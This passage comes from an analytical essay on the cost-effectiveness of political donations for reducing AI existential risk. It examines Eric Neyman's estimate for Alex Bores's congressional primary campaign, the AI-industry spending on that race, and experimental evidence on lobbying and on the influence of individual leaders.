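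The dispute doesn't affect most of the donor's comparisons. If a research grant and a meeting would both reduce the same risk over the same period, the value of a basis point cancels out. The dispute matters when she compares either one with something else, such as bed nets. If reducing the risk by a basis point saves 830,000 present lives, and a good health charity saves a life for $5,000, work on AI risk is the better buy when it costs less than about $4.2 billion per basis point. A project with an estimated cost of $100 million per basis point therefore appears to be about 40 times as good as the charity. But the charity's figure is supported by randomized trials, and the project's estimate has no comparable evidence behind it. If she starts from the view that a typical project on AI risk is about as good as bed nets, and uses the same prior spread of 1 and error of 2 as before, her estimate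 falls from 40 times as good to about twice as good.

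## A full calculation and its outcome: the Alex Bores campaign

A donor who doubts that an envoy can change a leader's mind can try to change who holds office. If she backs a candidate who already worries about AI, nobody has to persuade him, and his record may show whether he acts on his beliefs. This removes two of the weakest steps from the chain of probabilities and adds one, the chance that her money decides the election. Because elections leave records, she has more evidence for her estimate than she would with private meetings. But a candidate whom a few thousand dollars can help is usually seeking a much less powerful office than head of government.

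Alex Bores was such a candidate. He is a Democrat with a master's degree in computer science, and as a member of the New York State Assembly he sponsored the RAISE Act, which covers companies that spend more than $100 million on training an AI model. The version the legislature passed required these companies to follow a safety plan, report serious incidents to the state, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of killing or seriously injuring a hundred people. The governor signed a revised version in December 2025. By then Bores was running for the US House of Representatives in New York's 12th district, in Manhattan. The district is so Democratic that whoever wins the party's primary wins the seat.

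On 20 October 2025, the day Alex Bores announced his campaign, Eric Neyman published an estimate of how much a donation to it would affect existential risk. Neyman had been writing about political giving for several years.

### What a percentage point costs

A donation changes the result only if the candidate would otherwise have narrowly lost, so Neyman began with the chance that Bores would lose by fewer than 1,000 votes. He first assumed that the winner's margin was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 30 percentage points, which gives a 1 in 30 chance of a margin below one point. With three main candidates, Bores had a two in three chance of finishing in the top two and, if he did, an even chance of coming second. Multiplying these gives 1 in 90, or 1.1%. A more careful model, based on guesses of each candidate's vote share, gave 1.45%. Neyman expected about 90,000 votes, which made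 1,000 votes slightly more than one point, so he raised his estimate to 1.6%.

The rest of the calculation goes as follows:

- A campaign needs about $300 to gain one more vote, so 1,000 votes cost $300,000.
- Those votes have a 1.6% chance of deciding the race, so each percentage point of winning costs $300,000 ÷ 1.6 = $187,500.
- Money that arrives on launch day is worth 2.5 times as much as money in the election year, which lowers the price to $75,000.
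- Large donations may provoke opponents into spending more, which cancels 10% of the benefit and raises the price to about $83,000. Neyman rounded this to $85,000.

For money given later in 2025 he used a multiplier of 2, and the price came to $105,000.

The multiplier reflects the fact that politicians and unions don't want to waste an endorsement on someone with no chance, and a large total on the first day suggests that the candidate has one. Political operatives told Neyman that early money was worth two to four times as much as late money. He chose a multiplier near the low end because operatives benefit when donors hurry. A commenter in *Early spending research and Carrick Flynn* cites a 2017 study by Bonica, which found that early fundraising strongly predicted who won primaries. But expected winners also raise money early, so the study doesn't show how much an extra dollar helps.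 Flynn, an earlier congressional candidate, lost his primary despite about $13 million of support.

Neyman's 10% discount accounts for the opposing spending that donations to Bores would provoke. The likely opponent was a super PAC funded by the technology industry. A super PAC is a committee that may spend unlimited sums on an election if it doesn't coordinate with a candidate. Neyman thought there was an 80% chance that it would enter the race anyway, in which case it would spend $300,000 more for every extra $1 million Bores raised. The extra million would also make its entry five percentage points more likely, and entry would mean about $2 million in advertising against Bores. The expected response is 0.8 × $300,000 + 0.05 × $2 million = $340,000. He counted a super PAC's dollar as a quarter as effective as an early donation, so the response cancels about 8.5% of the benefit.

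A donor with $1 million could not have spent it all at $85,000 per percentage point, because the law limited each person to giving Bores $3,500 for the primary and $3,500 for the general election. One point at that price took about twelve people giving the maximum. The donor would have had to give the rest of her money through a super PAC. If that money had a quarter of the effect of direct donations, each point would cost $340,000.

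Donating could also hurt the donor's career. Political donations are public, and Neyman feared that a first donation to a Democrat could later keep someone from getting a federal job. He put the chance of this at about 10% for a technical researcher who wanted such a job. If that researcher has a 10% chance of wanting one and would do 3% as much good in it as Bores would do in Congress, the expected loss is 0.03% of the value of a Bores victory, while a $7,000 donation gains about 0.08%. Neyman doubled the chance of rejection for policy specialists. If, for illustration, a specialist has an even chance of wanting a federal job, the expected loss is 0.3%, so she does more good by not donating.

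### What the seat is worth

Neyman multiplied four figures to estimate how much a victory would lower the risk. He thought existential risk would be 5 percentage points lower if the US government made generally wise decisions about AI than if it made generally unwise ones. He gave Congress 10% of the responsibility for those decisions, and guessed that having Bores there would make Congress 2% better on AI. He then doubled the result because perhaps half of the expected good would come in other ways, such as a later post in the cabinet.

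The product is 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.02 × 2 = 0.0002, or two basis points. At $85,000 per percentage point, a whole victory works out to $8.5 million, although nobody could simply have bought the seat for that amount. Dividing this by the two basis points gives about $4.3 million per basis point, roughly a fortieth of the illustrative $167 million for approaching a head of government.

| Input | Neyman's value | Basis |
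|---|---|---|
| Votes cast | 90,000 | Turnout in earlier primaries |
| Chance of losing by under 1,000 votes | 1.6% | A model of guessed vote shares |
| Cost of one more vote | $300 | A rule of thumb of $100, tripled for New York |
| Value of launch-day money | 2.5 times that of later money | Conversations with political operatives |
| Discount for opposing money | 10% | Judgment |
| Difference between wise and unwise government | 5 percentage points | Judgment |
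| Congress's share | 10% | Judgment |
| Improvement in Congress | 2% | Judgment |
| Allowance for other routes | 2 times | Judgment |

Only the turnout comes directly from records, but some of the judgments can be checked against each other. Congress has 535 members, so an average member's share is about 0.19%. Neyman assumed ten times that for Bores, because Bores might be the only member to put AI safety first. He also thought that such a member could plausibly get $1 billion for AI safety into a huge government spending bill, and he put the expected gain at around $50 million a year for technical research. At Sempere's median price of $27 million per basis point, the $100 million expected over a two-year term would remove 3.7 basis points, or about 1.9 if government grants were half as effective as the safety community's spending. This funding alone could therefore justify the two basis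 points, but $50 million a year is a lot to expect of a newcomer.

The doubling is harder to defend. If Bores reached the House, Neyman gave him a 4% chance of later joining the cabinet, a 2% chance of becoming a governor and a 0.2% chance of becoming president. If those offices had to supply the second basis point by themselves, each would need to remove about 16 basis points on average. That is nearly as much as the 20 that the earlier example assumed for a helpful act by a head of government, and it seems high for a governor. (Neyman also hoped that a victory would encourage other legislators, which would ease the burden on the cabinet.)

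None of these figures can be negative, although a legislator can do harm. One reader of the estimate worried that Bores would resist a halt to AI development more firmly than an average Democrat, because he had described safety as good for innovation and praised state funding for an AI laboratory. A 20% chance that he would do harm instead of an equal amount of good would shrink the two basis points to 1.2 and raise the price to about $7.1 million. But donors knew much more about what Bores would do than an envoy usually knows about a president. In *Coming around to political donations*, a donor who did not want to repeat earlier mistakes was glad that voters had already had a chance to judge Bores.

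### A second opinion and an update

Three weeks after the launch, Dickens (2025) rebuilt the first half of the model in *Epistemic Spot Check*, replacing most of the single values with ranges. For money given after launch day, the middle half of his results ran from $36,000 to $380,000 per percentage point. That range spans a factor of 11, compared with about four for Neyman's. Its midpoint on a log scale is $117,000, close to Neyman's $105,000.

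The cost of a vote had the largest effect on the answer. After 15 minutes with the research literature, Dickens thought $300 was about right, but the middle half of his range spanned a factor of ten. He estimated that he could give a more confident figure after another five to ten hours of reading. He described the multiplier for early money and the discount for opposing money as completely made up, and suspected that the discount was too small. Turnout was also uncertain, since about 90,000 people voted in each of the district's 2020, 2022 and 2024 primaries, but only 45,000 did in 2018 and 17,000 in 2016.

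Dickens stopped at the election, though he wrote that donors really care about the cost of preventing extinction and that this is much harder to estimate. As a rough illustration, if each of Neyman's four political estimates is as uncertain as Dickens's estimate of the cost of a vote, and the errors are independent and lognormal, the middle half of the distribution for a victory's worth runs from 0.2 to 20 basis points. Once the uncertainty about winning is included, the middle half of the distribution for the final price runs from about $0.4 million to $78 million per basis point, with a one in four chance that the donor pays more.

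Neyman revised his figures on 27 April 2026, in *Update on the Alex Bores campaign*. He had raised his estimate of Bores's chance of winning from 20% to 30%, in line with prediction markets. The closer race made a donation about 1.5 times as likely to matter, but he cut the value of each dollar by a factor of about 2.5 because so much money had already come in. He now estimated that a $3,500 donation would gain about five votes, at $700 each, and add a little over 0.01 percentage points to Bores's chance.

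That is roughly $350,000 a point, or four times the launch-day price. Most of the increase came from the loss of the launch-day bonus, which Neyman had always expected. The new information raised the price by only about two thirds. If a victory was still worth two basis points, the cost was now $17.5 million per basis point. Neyman thought a victory had become more valuable because the campaign had made Bores nationally known on AI, but he didn't say how much more.

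At $700 a vote, volunteering had become competitive. *Gears for political races*, a volunteer's account, estimates that a good canvasser gains a third of a vote an hour and a weaker one a tenth. An hour on a Manhattan street corner was therefore worth $70 to $233 to the campaign. Neyman guessed that talking to strangers gained less, about one vote every five to ten hours, but he thought that someone talking to friends in the district might gain about one an hour.

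### The result and the money

Micah Lasher, another member of the State Assembly and a former aide to Jerry Nadler, the retiring congressman, was the leading candidate throughout. He won the primary on 23 June with 39% of the vote to Bores's 35%, and Jack Schlossberg, President Kennedy's grandson, came third with 10%, according to Jewish Insider's *Micah Lasher, experienced lawmaker with close ties to Jewish community, wins race* (2026). These shares are from election night, when the count was not quite complete. On a turnout of 90,000, the gap between Lasher and Bores would be about 3,600 votes.

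Transformer's *What Alex Bores' defeat tells us about AI politics* reports that groups with an interest in AI spent more than $27 million on the race. Lasher had a rich supporter of his own.

| Spender | Side | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs and Democracy PAC, part of the Public First network, which Anthropic funds indirectly | For Bores | over $13 million |
| You Can Push Back, funded by the crypto executive Chris Larsen | For Bores | $3.3 million |
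| DREAM NYC, backed by AI workers and people linked to effective altruism | For Bores | $2.5 million |
| Leading the Future, funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, among others | Against Bores | over $8 million |
| Michael Bloomberg, former mayor of New York | For Lasher | at least $10 million |

One defeat is very weak evidence against a 20% forecast, because a candidate with a 20% chance loses four times in five. In November the prediction market Kalshi had put Bores at 10%. His defeat favours the market's forecast over Neyman's by only nine to eight, the ratio of a 90% chance of losing to an 80% chance. If 20% were right, it would take nearly 70 such races, on average, for the results to favour 20% over 10% by 20 to 1. Neyman expected an opportunity this good perhaps once every couple of years.

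The vote shares are more informative. In October Neyman guessed 35% for Lasher and 25% for Bores. Bores did ten points better than that, and the race was closer than Neyman expected, but not close enough for an ordinary donation to matter. The estimate always assumed that the donations would probably change nothing, so this outcome doesn't make them a mistake. Neither Neyman nor Dickens appears to have published an assessment since the vote.

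The spending does provide a test of the assumed cost per vote. At $300 a vote, the $19 million from Bores's outside supporters would have gained him about 63,000 votes, but he received about 31,500 on a turnout of 90,000. Neyman's estimate implies that a dollar spent by a super PAC gains a little over half as many votes as a dollar donated late in the campaign, so $600 a vote may be a fairer assumption. Even at that rate, the money would account for every vote Bores got, so the average cost per vote must have been a good deal higher.

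It is hard to tell how much higher, because both sides spent heavily. Leading the Future and Bloomberg together spent at least $18 million, nearly as much as Bores's supporters. The result could have been the same whether money was very effective and the two sums cancelled out, or money had no effect. Polling allows a rough estimate. According to Transformer, an independent poll in April had Bores nine points behind, and much of the money for him arrived late in the race. He lost by four points. If his supporters' $19 million achieved only that five-point improvement, or about 4,500 votes, each vote cost around $4,200. This may be too pessimistic, since the money may also have prevented losses from the advertising against him. The estimate also relies on a single poll, which can easily be several points out.

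A simple model of diminishing returns gives a figure between these. Suppose votes gained grow with the logarithm of a side's spending, so the cost of the next vote rises in proportion to total spending. Neyman's figure of $300 a vote was for a campaign that had spent about $3 million. At $20 million, the same curve gives $2,000 a vote. If the race was as close as he thought in April, a percentage point of win probability then costs about $830,000, and reducing risk by a basis point costs about $42 million. On this illustrative curve, a donor who gave near the end paid ten times the launch-day price for the same chance of victory. The illustrative research grant, at $53 million per basis point, might have done about as well.

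The discount for opposing money was probably also too small. Neyman expected the hostile super PAC to spend about $2 million if donations to Bores drew it into the race, and it spent more than $8 million. But the discount depends on how much of that spending the donations provoked, and Leading the Future chose Bores as its main target because of his position on AI. Even a much stronger response to the donations would have changed the price only moderately, and an error in the cost of a vote matters far more. If every dollar for Bores had drawn a full dollar against him, instead of 34 cents, the discount would have been 25% and the launch-day price $100,000.

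Neyman's model also left out spending that helped Bores. Transformer attributes the size of the safety groups' support to a backlash against Leading the Future, so some of the $19 million was a response to the attacks. A donor in October who expected to be one of a few hundred supporters was joining a much larger effort.

### Whether the attacks helped him

Neyman came to believe that the attacks had raised Bores's chance of winning. He had expected Bores to say little about AI, which wasn't a prominent issue for voters. After Leading the Future made him its main target, Bores talked about AI constantly, and national newspapers and podcasts covered him as the man whom AI billionaires wanted to stop. Jewish Insider likewise credits spending by AI-linked groups with raising his profile.

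The market prices are consistent with this. Kalshi's estimate of Bores's chance of winning rose from 10% when Leading the Future entered the race to 31% on the day before the vote. Lasher's also rose, from 61% to 68%, because the other candidates' chances fell. Counting only the two of them, Bores went from 14% to 31%, still a large improvement. The attacks could have caused this, but so could his campaigning, his new endorsements and the millions of dollars he drew from groups that support regulation over the same months. The publicity may also have come mostly from the first attacks, in which case Leading the Future's first million dollars helped him and the next seven million hurt him.

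If provoking opponents helps a candidate, the 10% discount should be a bonus. But a donor shouldn't count on this, because Bores had an unusually good answer to the attacks: his opponents were wealthy executives and the voters were Manhattan Democrats. Voters also had plenty else to consider. Jewish Insider describes Israel as a key focus of the race, and *How a New York Primary Wound Up at the Center* (Nichols, 2026) describes other contenders who ran on the rule of law, public health and the Kennedy name. The result is therefore a poor measure of how many people wanted a congressman who would regulate AI.

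Those who did want one may have got someone similar in Lasher, who promised to support a national moratorium on building data centres, resist government use of AI for mass surveillance, and champion insurance for lost wages. In his victory speech, he told the two big AI companies that he wouldn't take his cues from either. Rogelberg (2026) put this more bluntly in the headline of *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, writing that the winner "told them both to get lost".

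The value of a Bores victory depends on how much more he would have lowered the risk than Lasher will, which is the counterfactual effect. If Lasher does a quarter as much as Bores would have done, a Bores victory was worth 1.5 basis points instead of two, and the launch-day price rises from $4.3 million to $5.7 million per basis point. If he does half as much, it rises to $8.5 million. Lasher's promises suggest a smaller share than that. They mostly concern jobs, surveillance and data centres, while Bores wanted independent safety tests for the most advanced models and plans for shutting AI down in an emergency. A moratorium on data centres could slow AI more than any of these measures, but one new member of the House can't impose it.

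### What a defeat costs

Neyman thought that Leading the Future mainly wanted to frighten other legislators. If Bores lost, it could take credit whether or not it had caused the loss. Friends who work on AI policy in Washington told Neyman that advisers were already warning members of Congress against supporting AI safety. The model for this strategy was Fairshake, a super PAC funded by the crypto industry. In 2024 it spent more than $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, who lost.

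This changes the calculation in two opposite ways. Suppose a Bores victory removes two basis points of risk and a highly publicised defeat adds half a basis point by scaring others. The difference between winning and losing is then 2.5 basis points, so each extra percentage point in his chance of winning is worth a quarter more than before, and the price per basis point falls by a fifth. The harm from a defeat is therefore a reason to give more to a campaign that is already under way.

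This is a reason for caution for someone deciding whether to start such a fight. Neyman's estimate covers only the extra donation. At a 20% chance of winning, the candidacy as a whole is worth 0.2 × 2 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0 basis points, and at 30% it is worth 0.25. People who encourage an underdog to run, or turn his race into a national test of the industry's power, need to account for the likely defeat.

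The threat was expensive, and there is some evidence about whether it worked. Leading the Future spent $27.4 million on primaries across the country in 2026, nearly 30% of it to defeat Bores, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. By the autumn, both the industry's groups and their opponents had grown more cautious. The Intercept analyzed election filings and found that the two largest AI networks had spent $50.7 million in the primaries but put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races, according to HR News' *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026).

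The general election in November went badly for the industry. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026) report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn't stop winning* that Brown won a Senate seat again in Ohio after campaigning on voters' unease about data centres, and that Manny Rutinel, who had made his support for state AI laws central to his campaign, won a House seat in Colorado. Bores told them that an alliance with the worst parts of the AI industry was "just kryptonite for a campaign".

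He had an obvious interest in that conclusion, and it was a very good year for Democrats, so many of the Republicans the industry backed would have lost whatever voters felt about AI. Several Republicans whom Public First supported also lost. Super PACs can also get results without winning many races. Saurav Ghosh of the Campaign Legal Center, which works on campaign finance, argued in Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) that the spending was working and would bring results once the new Congress took office. Leading the Future intends to keep spending in the 2028 campaign. A legislator considering sponsoring a bill like the RAISE Act therefore still has to take into account $8 million of hostile advertising, though she also knows that the last person to face it started as a 10% outsider and finished four points behind the favourite.

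## Experiments and statistics on influencing officials

A donor who tries to persuade officials rather than elect them can't use election returns to measure success. A legislator who votes the right way after a briefing might have done so anyway. Political scientists address this problem by randomly choosing which officials to approach. Those approached and those left alone should then differ on average only in the approach, so any later difference in their behavior estimates its counterfactual effect. Researchers have run several such experiments on American legislators and a large one on Brazilian mayors. None was about AI, and nobody appears to have run one on extinction risk.

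One can still compare the results with the chain of probabilities for approaching a head of government. The illustrative figures there were a 20% chance that a proper conversation persuades the leader, a 30% chance that a persuaded leader acts, and a 50% chance that the action would not have happened otherwise. Multiplied, they imply that one conversation raises the chance that the leader acts by 3 percentage points.

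### What lobbying records can't show

Lobbying is well documented, but lobbyists choose whom to lobby, so comparing the officials they lobby with the rest can badly misstate their effect. Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of a legislature's friendly members and 30% of its doubtful members would support a bill without any lobbying. If lobbyists visit only the doubtful members and raise their support by 10 percentage points, support is 40% among the members they visited and 90% among the rest, so lobbying appears to have lowered support by 50 points. If they instead visit only the friendly members and change nobody's mind, lobbying appears to have raised support by 60 points.

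*Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) cites a review in which more than three quarters of the research on campaign money was inconclusive or reached opposite conclusions. Any count of officials who agree to something after a briefing, including ControlAI's, is also inconclusive about the briefing's effect unless there is a comparable group that nobody briefed.

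Following whole issues instead of single legislators doesn't solve the problem. Frank Baumgartner and colleagues tracked 98 issues in Washington for a book published in 2009, and on most of them policy did not change. Both sides had lobbyists, so this outcome was a defeat for the groups that wanted change and a victory for those that didn't. Butler and Miller (2022), in *Does Lobbying Affect Bill Advancement*, note that few studies connect lobbying to a bill's final outcome, partly because few legislatures publish who lobbied on which bill.

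In a 2014 study, Marianne Bertrand, Matilde Bombardini and Francesco Trebbi found that lobbyists tend to follow the politicians they know, taking up new subjects when those politicians change committees. Clients paid for both expertise and connections, and seemed to pay more for connections. Hiring someone who knows a leader would probably help a donor get a meeting, but it may not get her anything more.

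### Getting the meeting

Kalla and Broockman tested whether donors get better meetings. In the summer of 2013, the liberal group CREDO Action was looking for cosponsors for a bill to ban a chemical. It emailed the offices of 191 members of the House of Representatives, all from one party, and asked for half an hour with about a dozen of its members who lived nearby. All the people who would attend had given money to political campaigns. The emails to 64 randomly chosen offices called them donors, and the emails to the other 127 called them constituents. (No email claimed that they had given to the representative in question.)

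| Who agreed to meet the group | Described as constituents | Described as donors |
|---|---|---|
| The representative | 2.4% | 7.8% |
| The representative or the chief of staff | 2.4% | 12.5% |
| Any senior official | 5.5% | 18.8% |
| Anyone at all | 43.3% | 48.4% |

Offices were about equally willing to send somebody, but the donors met more senior people. A simple calculation from the counts gives the 13-percentage-point gap for senior officials a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3 to 24 points. For representatives themselves, the gap was five meetings against three, and one that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time.

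The 5% chance of access in the donor's chain falls between the two figures for representatives. A head of government gets many more requests for meetings than a representative does. On the other hand, CREDO Action sent at most two emails to each office. Kalla and Broockman think that phone calls or visits would have secured more meetings, and the donor's envoy has a year and a travel budget to try both.

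Access is far easier at lower levels of government. In an experiment in a Southern state legislature, a volunteer who already knew many of the members met 22 of the 24 assigned to him. Donor status may also matter less at these levels. For *Do political donors have greater access to government officials*, Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez sent public records requests to municipalities in five states and found no evidence that donors got better treatment, though the law obliges officials to answer such requests. *Getting a High Heel in the Door* suggests that the match between the group and the official matters too. In that 2020 experiment, female state legislators were twice as likely as male ones to respond to a women's group that simply asked for a meeting.

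The meetings with CREDO Action seem to have changed little. Only nine representatives cosponsored the bill during the study, at the same rate in both groups, and several of them had never answered the emails. Kalla and Broockman acknowledge that with so few cosponsors, the experiment was unlikely to detect an effect.

### Changing a legislator's position

Messages from voters have the best record. Daniel Bergan of Michigan State University told MSUToday (2023) that he worked with coalitions urging citizens to contact their lawmakers about major bills in New Hampshire and Michigan. The New Hampshire experiment tested emails, and Bergan calls their effect on legislators "substantial" in his conclusion, reprinted in Better Democracy NZ's *Does grassroots lobbying work* (2009).

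In Michigan, citizens phoned legislators about a bill. Bergan and Richard Cole found that the calls raised the probability of supporting it by about 12 percentage points, according to the abstract published by Washington Monthly. Bergan (2015) writes in *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote* that one call was enough to count as contact, and that the effect did not depend on the legislator's party or sex or on how competitive the district was. The Michigan legislature has only 148 members, so if half of them get calls and opinion is evenly divided, a simple comparison of the two halves has a margin of error of about 16 points. To distinguish a 12-point effect from chance, the analysis has to remove a lot of noise, for instance by controlling for party.

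Calls may work because legislators know little about what voters think. In a field experiment for his dissertation, *Understanding and Reducing Bias among Political and Social Elites*, Kalla (2018) found that most state legislators weren't interested in learning about public opinion. A campaign that changes many minds might therefore have no effect on a legislator until some of those people get in touch. The effect is probably weaker at higher levels. Federal representatives have more constituents and get more mail, as *Writing Your Representatives* points out, and a president gets even more.

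Lobbyists did much worse. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports four experiments in which a lobbyist gave policy information to randomly chosen state legislators. The first involved 81 members of a lower house in the South. The lobbyist, a disabled veteran who had once been an intern there, briefed legislators face to face on four of sixteen bills to help veterans. They cosponsored 13.5% of the bills he briefed them on, compared with 16.3% in the comparison group. Adjusted for each bill's popularity, the estimated effect was −1.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −5.3 to 2.9.

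The other three experiments took place in a Northern state with a well-paid, full-time legislature. In 2016 and again in 2017, a college's lobbyist asked more than 200 legislators to tweet their support for two items in the state budget, and sent each legislator a page of research on one of the items, chosen at random. The estimated effects of the research were −1.4 and −0.9 points. Sending the research in both years didn't help either. Support was 1.2% (one case) among legislators who got it both times and 2.4% (two cases) among those who never did. In 2018 the president of a trade association wrote to 96 of 196 legislators about student aid, and none of the 196 tweeted about it.

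Pooling the three experiments in which anybody responded, weighted by precision, gives an effect of about −1.2 points, with an interval from −3.1 to 0.7. This estimate is rough because cosponsoring a bill and posting a tweet are different acts, and many people took part twice. Even so, a lobbyist's expertise alone seems unlikely to win over many legislators.

Who delivers the information may matter. In the Southern experiment, a staff member who worked for the legislature's veterans' caucus gave the same briefings to other legislators, who cosponsored 26.7% of the bills. Camp and colleagues conclude that legislators find their own nonpartisan staff more credible than outsiders. But two popular bills were assigned to the staff member more often than expected by chance. Adjusting for this reduces the estimated effect from about 10 points to 4, with an interval from −2.1 to 10.1, so this result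 doesn't show that the staff member persuaded anyone. An experiment a year earlier with the same person in the same legislature provides better evidence. It found that cosponsorship increased by about 5 points.

The setting may matter as well. *Social Lobbying*, by Christian Grose and three colleagues, reports on an experiment that a lobbying firm ran in another state legislature. Legislators whom the firm lobbied socially were more likely to support its client's position in public than those it lobbied at the office or didn't lobby, according to Climate Advocacy Lab's *Audience*. Camp and colleagues say that support for an education item in the budget rose by 12 points, but only when the lobbyist took the legislator's aide to dinner. One of the four researchers is a partner in a firm called K Street Consulting, according to the biographies in Sadhwani, Lopez and colleagues' *When lobbyists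 and legislators socialize*, and a lobbying firm has an interest in showing that social lobbying works.

### Mayors who heard about research

The closest thing to an experiment on heads of government comes from Brazil, where voters elect mayors directly and mayors have wide powers over local policy. For *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Hjort, Moreira and colleagues worked with a national association of municipalities at its convention for newly elected and re-elected mayors. They randomly invited 881 of the 1,818 mayors in the experiment to a 45-minute session on raising tax revenue. The speaker described studies showing that people pay more of their taxes when the government sends them a reminder letter, and the mayors left with a short written summary.

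About 38% of the invited mayors came. Between 15 and 24 months later, the researchers telephoned the municipalities and asked whether they were sending reminders. In the comparison group, 32% were. Attending the session raised the chance of sending reminders by an estimated 10.3 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.1 to 20.7. The estimate was almost the same when the researchers used only the answers of tax officials, who had little reason to flatter them. Because most invited mayors didn't attend, an invitation raised the chance by only about 4 points.

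A second experiment tested whether 764 municipal officials, most of them mayors, would change their beliefs in response to research. Officials estimated how much a programme for young children would raise test scores, and could then give up some of their prize-draw tickets to see a real study. On average they gave up tickets worth about $36. They moved their estimates towards the study's result, and further when the study was large, although about a quarter did not change theirs. They showed no sign of accepting only findings that suited them.

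This is encouraging for anyone who thinks leaders will listen to evidence. But Hjort and colleagues chose a policy that was cheap, easy to carry out and not obviously controversial, and it promised mayors more money. They warn that a change of belief may not lead to action when a policy is expensive or politically sensitive. They also can't rule out that a recommendation from the same people, without any research, would have worked as well.

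### Why the results disagree

| Study | Approach | Outcome | Effect in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalla and Broockman | Describing visitors as donors | Meeting with a senior official | 13 | 3 to 24 |
| Camp and colleagues | Briefing by an outside advocate | Cosponsoring a bill | −1.2 | −5.3 to 2.9 |
| Camp and colleagues | Briefing by a staff member | Cosponsoring a bill | 4.0 | −2.1 to 10.1 |
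| Camp and colleagues | Research from a lobbyist, 2016 | Tweeting support | −1.4 | −4.1 to 1.3 |
| Camp and colleagues | Research from a lobbyist, 2017 | Tweeting support | −0.9 | −4.2 to 2.4 |
| Hjort and colleagues | Session on research for mayors | Adopting a policy | 10.3 | −0.1 to 20.7 |

Some of the disagreement is probably due to chance. Suppose a briefing raises support from 10% to 15%, and researchers test it by comparing two groups of 100 legislators. Only a difference of about 9 points or more would be statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce it. Roughly four in five such experiments would therefore find no significant effect, and the rest would report an effect of at least about 9 points, when the true effect is 5. A donor who hears mainly about the successes will overestimate the effect even if every researcher was careful, which is another example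 of the optimizer's curse.

Officials also had more to gain from some requests than from others. A mayor who sends reminder letters collects more tax, and a legislator who listens to callers may keep their votes. The veterans' advocate could offer neither revenue nor votes. His bills all had drawbacks, such as lost tax revenue or opposition from businesses, so a legislator might reasonably have liked some of them less after the briefing.

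Camp and colleagues' lobbyists arrived when the text of the bills was largely settled. The researchers suggest that lobbying may have more influence earlier, when someone is deciding whether to write a bill or what to put in it. They also mention what statisticians call the piranha problem. Party leaders, donors, journalists, voters and lobbyists all try to influence the same vote, so a legislator has to ignore most of them most of the time, and they can't all have large, consistent and independent effects on it.

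The chain assumes 3 points per conversation, which is well inside the interval for the mayors and just above the interval for the advocate's briefings. This assumption therefore looks reasonable if the leader has something to gain from the request, and generous if he doesn't.

### Whether one leader makes a difference

An envoy who persuades a leader achieves little if anyone in that office would have done much the same. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter*, tested whether individual leaders affect economic growth. (This is Benjamin Jones, not the Jones who calculated how much to spend on AI risk.) They studied 57 national leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents between 1945 and 2000, because the timing of a heart attack or a plane crash has nothing to do with the economy. Simply comparing growth under different leaders would be misleading, because the economy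 also affects who holds office, as when voters remove a leader in a recession.

For each leader, they compared average growth in the five years before and after the death, leaving out the year of the death itself. They squared each change and divided it by the variance expected from that country's ordinary fluctuations in growth. The average of these ratios, which they call *J*, should be about 1 if leaders make no difference. It was 1.31, and chance would produce a value that high about 6% of the time. A second test ranked each change among the other changes in the same country's history, and found a pattern so strong that chance would produce it less than 2% of the time. When they pretended that the deaths had happened five or six years earlier, the pattern disappeared.

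The size of the effect follows from *J*. If successive leaders are unrelated in quality, the effect on annual growth of a leader who is one standard deviation better is

√[(*J* − 1) × (standard deviation of annual growth)² ÷ number of years]

The standard deviation was about 6 percentage points and the period was five years, so the effect is √(0.31 × 36 ÷ 5), or about 1.5 points of growth a year, which is very large. Mozambique's economy shrank by 7.7% a year under Samora Machel, who died in a plane crash in 1986, and grew by 2.4% a year from then until the data end in 2000, though a single case could be a coincidence.

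Nearly all of the effect came from autocrats. *J* was 1.62 for the 29 autocrats, which corresponds to 2.1 points of growth a year, and 1.00 for the 22 democratic leaders, the value expected if leaders made no difference. Among autocrats, the effect was strongest for the nine who ruled without political parties and absent for the fifteen whose countries had them. So the constraints on a leader seem to determine how much he matters as an individual.

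Donors may still have reason to try to influence presidents and prime ministers in democracies. Twenty-two deaths are a small sample, and growth figures are so noisy that a moderate effect could easily go undetected. Growth also depends on the decisions of millions of people, which makes it a hard test of a leader's influence. A democratic leader with no visible effect on growth may still be able to restrict access to an AI model within days, as the US government did in June 2026.

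It is also unclear whether the findings apply to the decisions that matter most for AI. Jones and Olken found unusual changes in inflation after autocrats died, but no convincing changes in trade policy. They found no convincing changes in armed conflict after the deaths of any kind of leader, though wars are rare enough that their test could have missed a real effect. A decision to race a rival or make a treaty with it is probably more like a decision about war than one about inflation.

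The average change in growth after a leader's death was almost exactly zero. Some new leaders raised growth and others lowered it, and neither the old leader's age nor his time in office predicted which. *Leader Value Added*, a later study of national leaders since 1950, points out that this result is evidence that leaders matter in general but provides little evidence about any particular one. A death also replaces everything about a leader, including his friends, temper and views on every subject. An envoy hopes to change a leader's mind about one subject, so a conversation should have a much smaller effect than a death.

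### Why nobody can run the experiment the donor wants

The obvious next step is to brief a random half of some group of officials about extinction risk and see how many support an international ban. The number of people this needs depends on the size of the effect. If the share who agree is *p*₁ without the briefing and *p*₂ with it, each group needs about

7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

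The 7.85 comes from the conventional standards of a 5% chance of finding an effect when the briefing has none and an 80% chance (the power) of detecting the effect when it is real. For a rise from 10% to 15%, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.1275) ÷ 0.0025, or about 680 people in each group.

| Rise in agreement | Officials needed in each group | Officials needed in total |
|---|---|---|
| From 10% to 11% | 14,700 | 29,500 |
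| From 10% to 15% | 680 | 1,370 |
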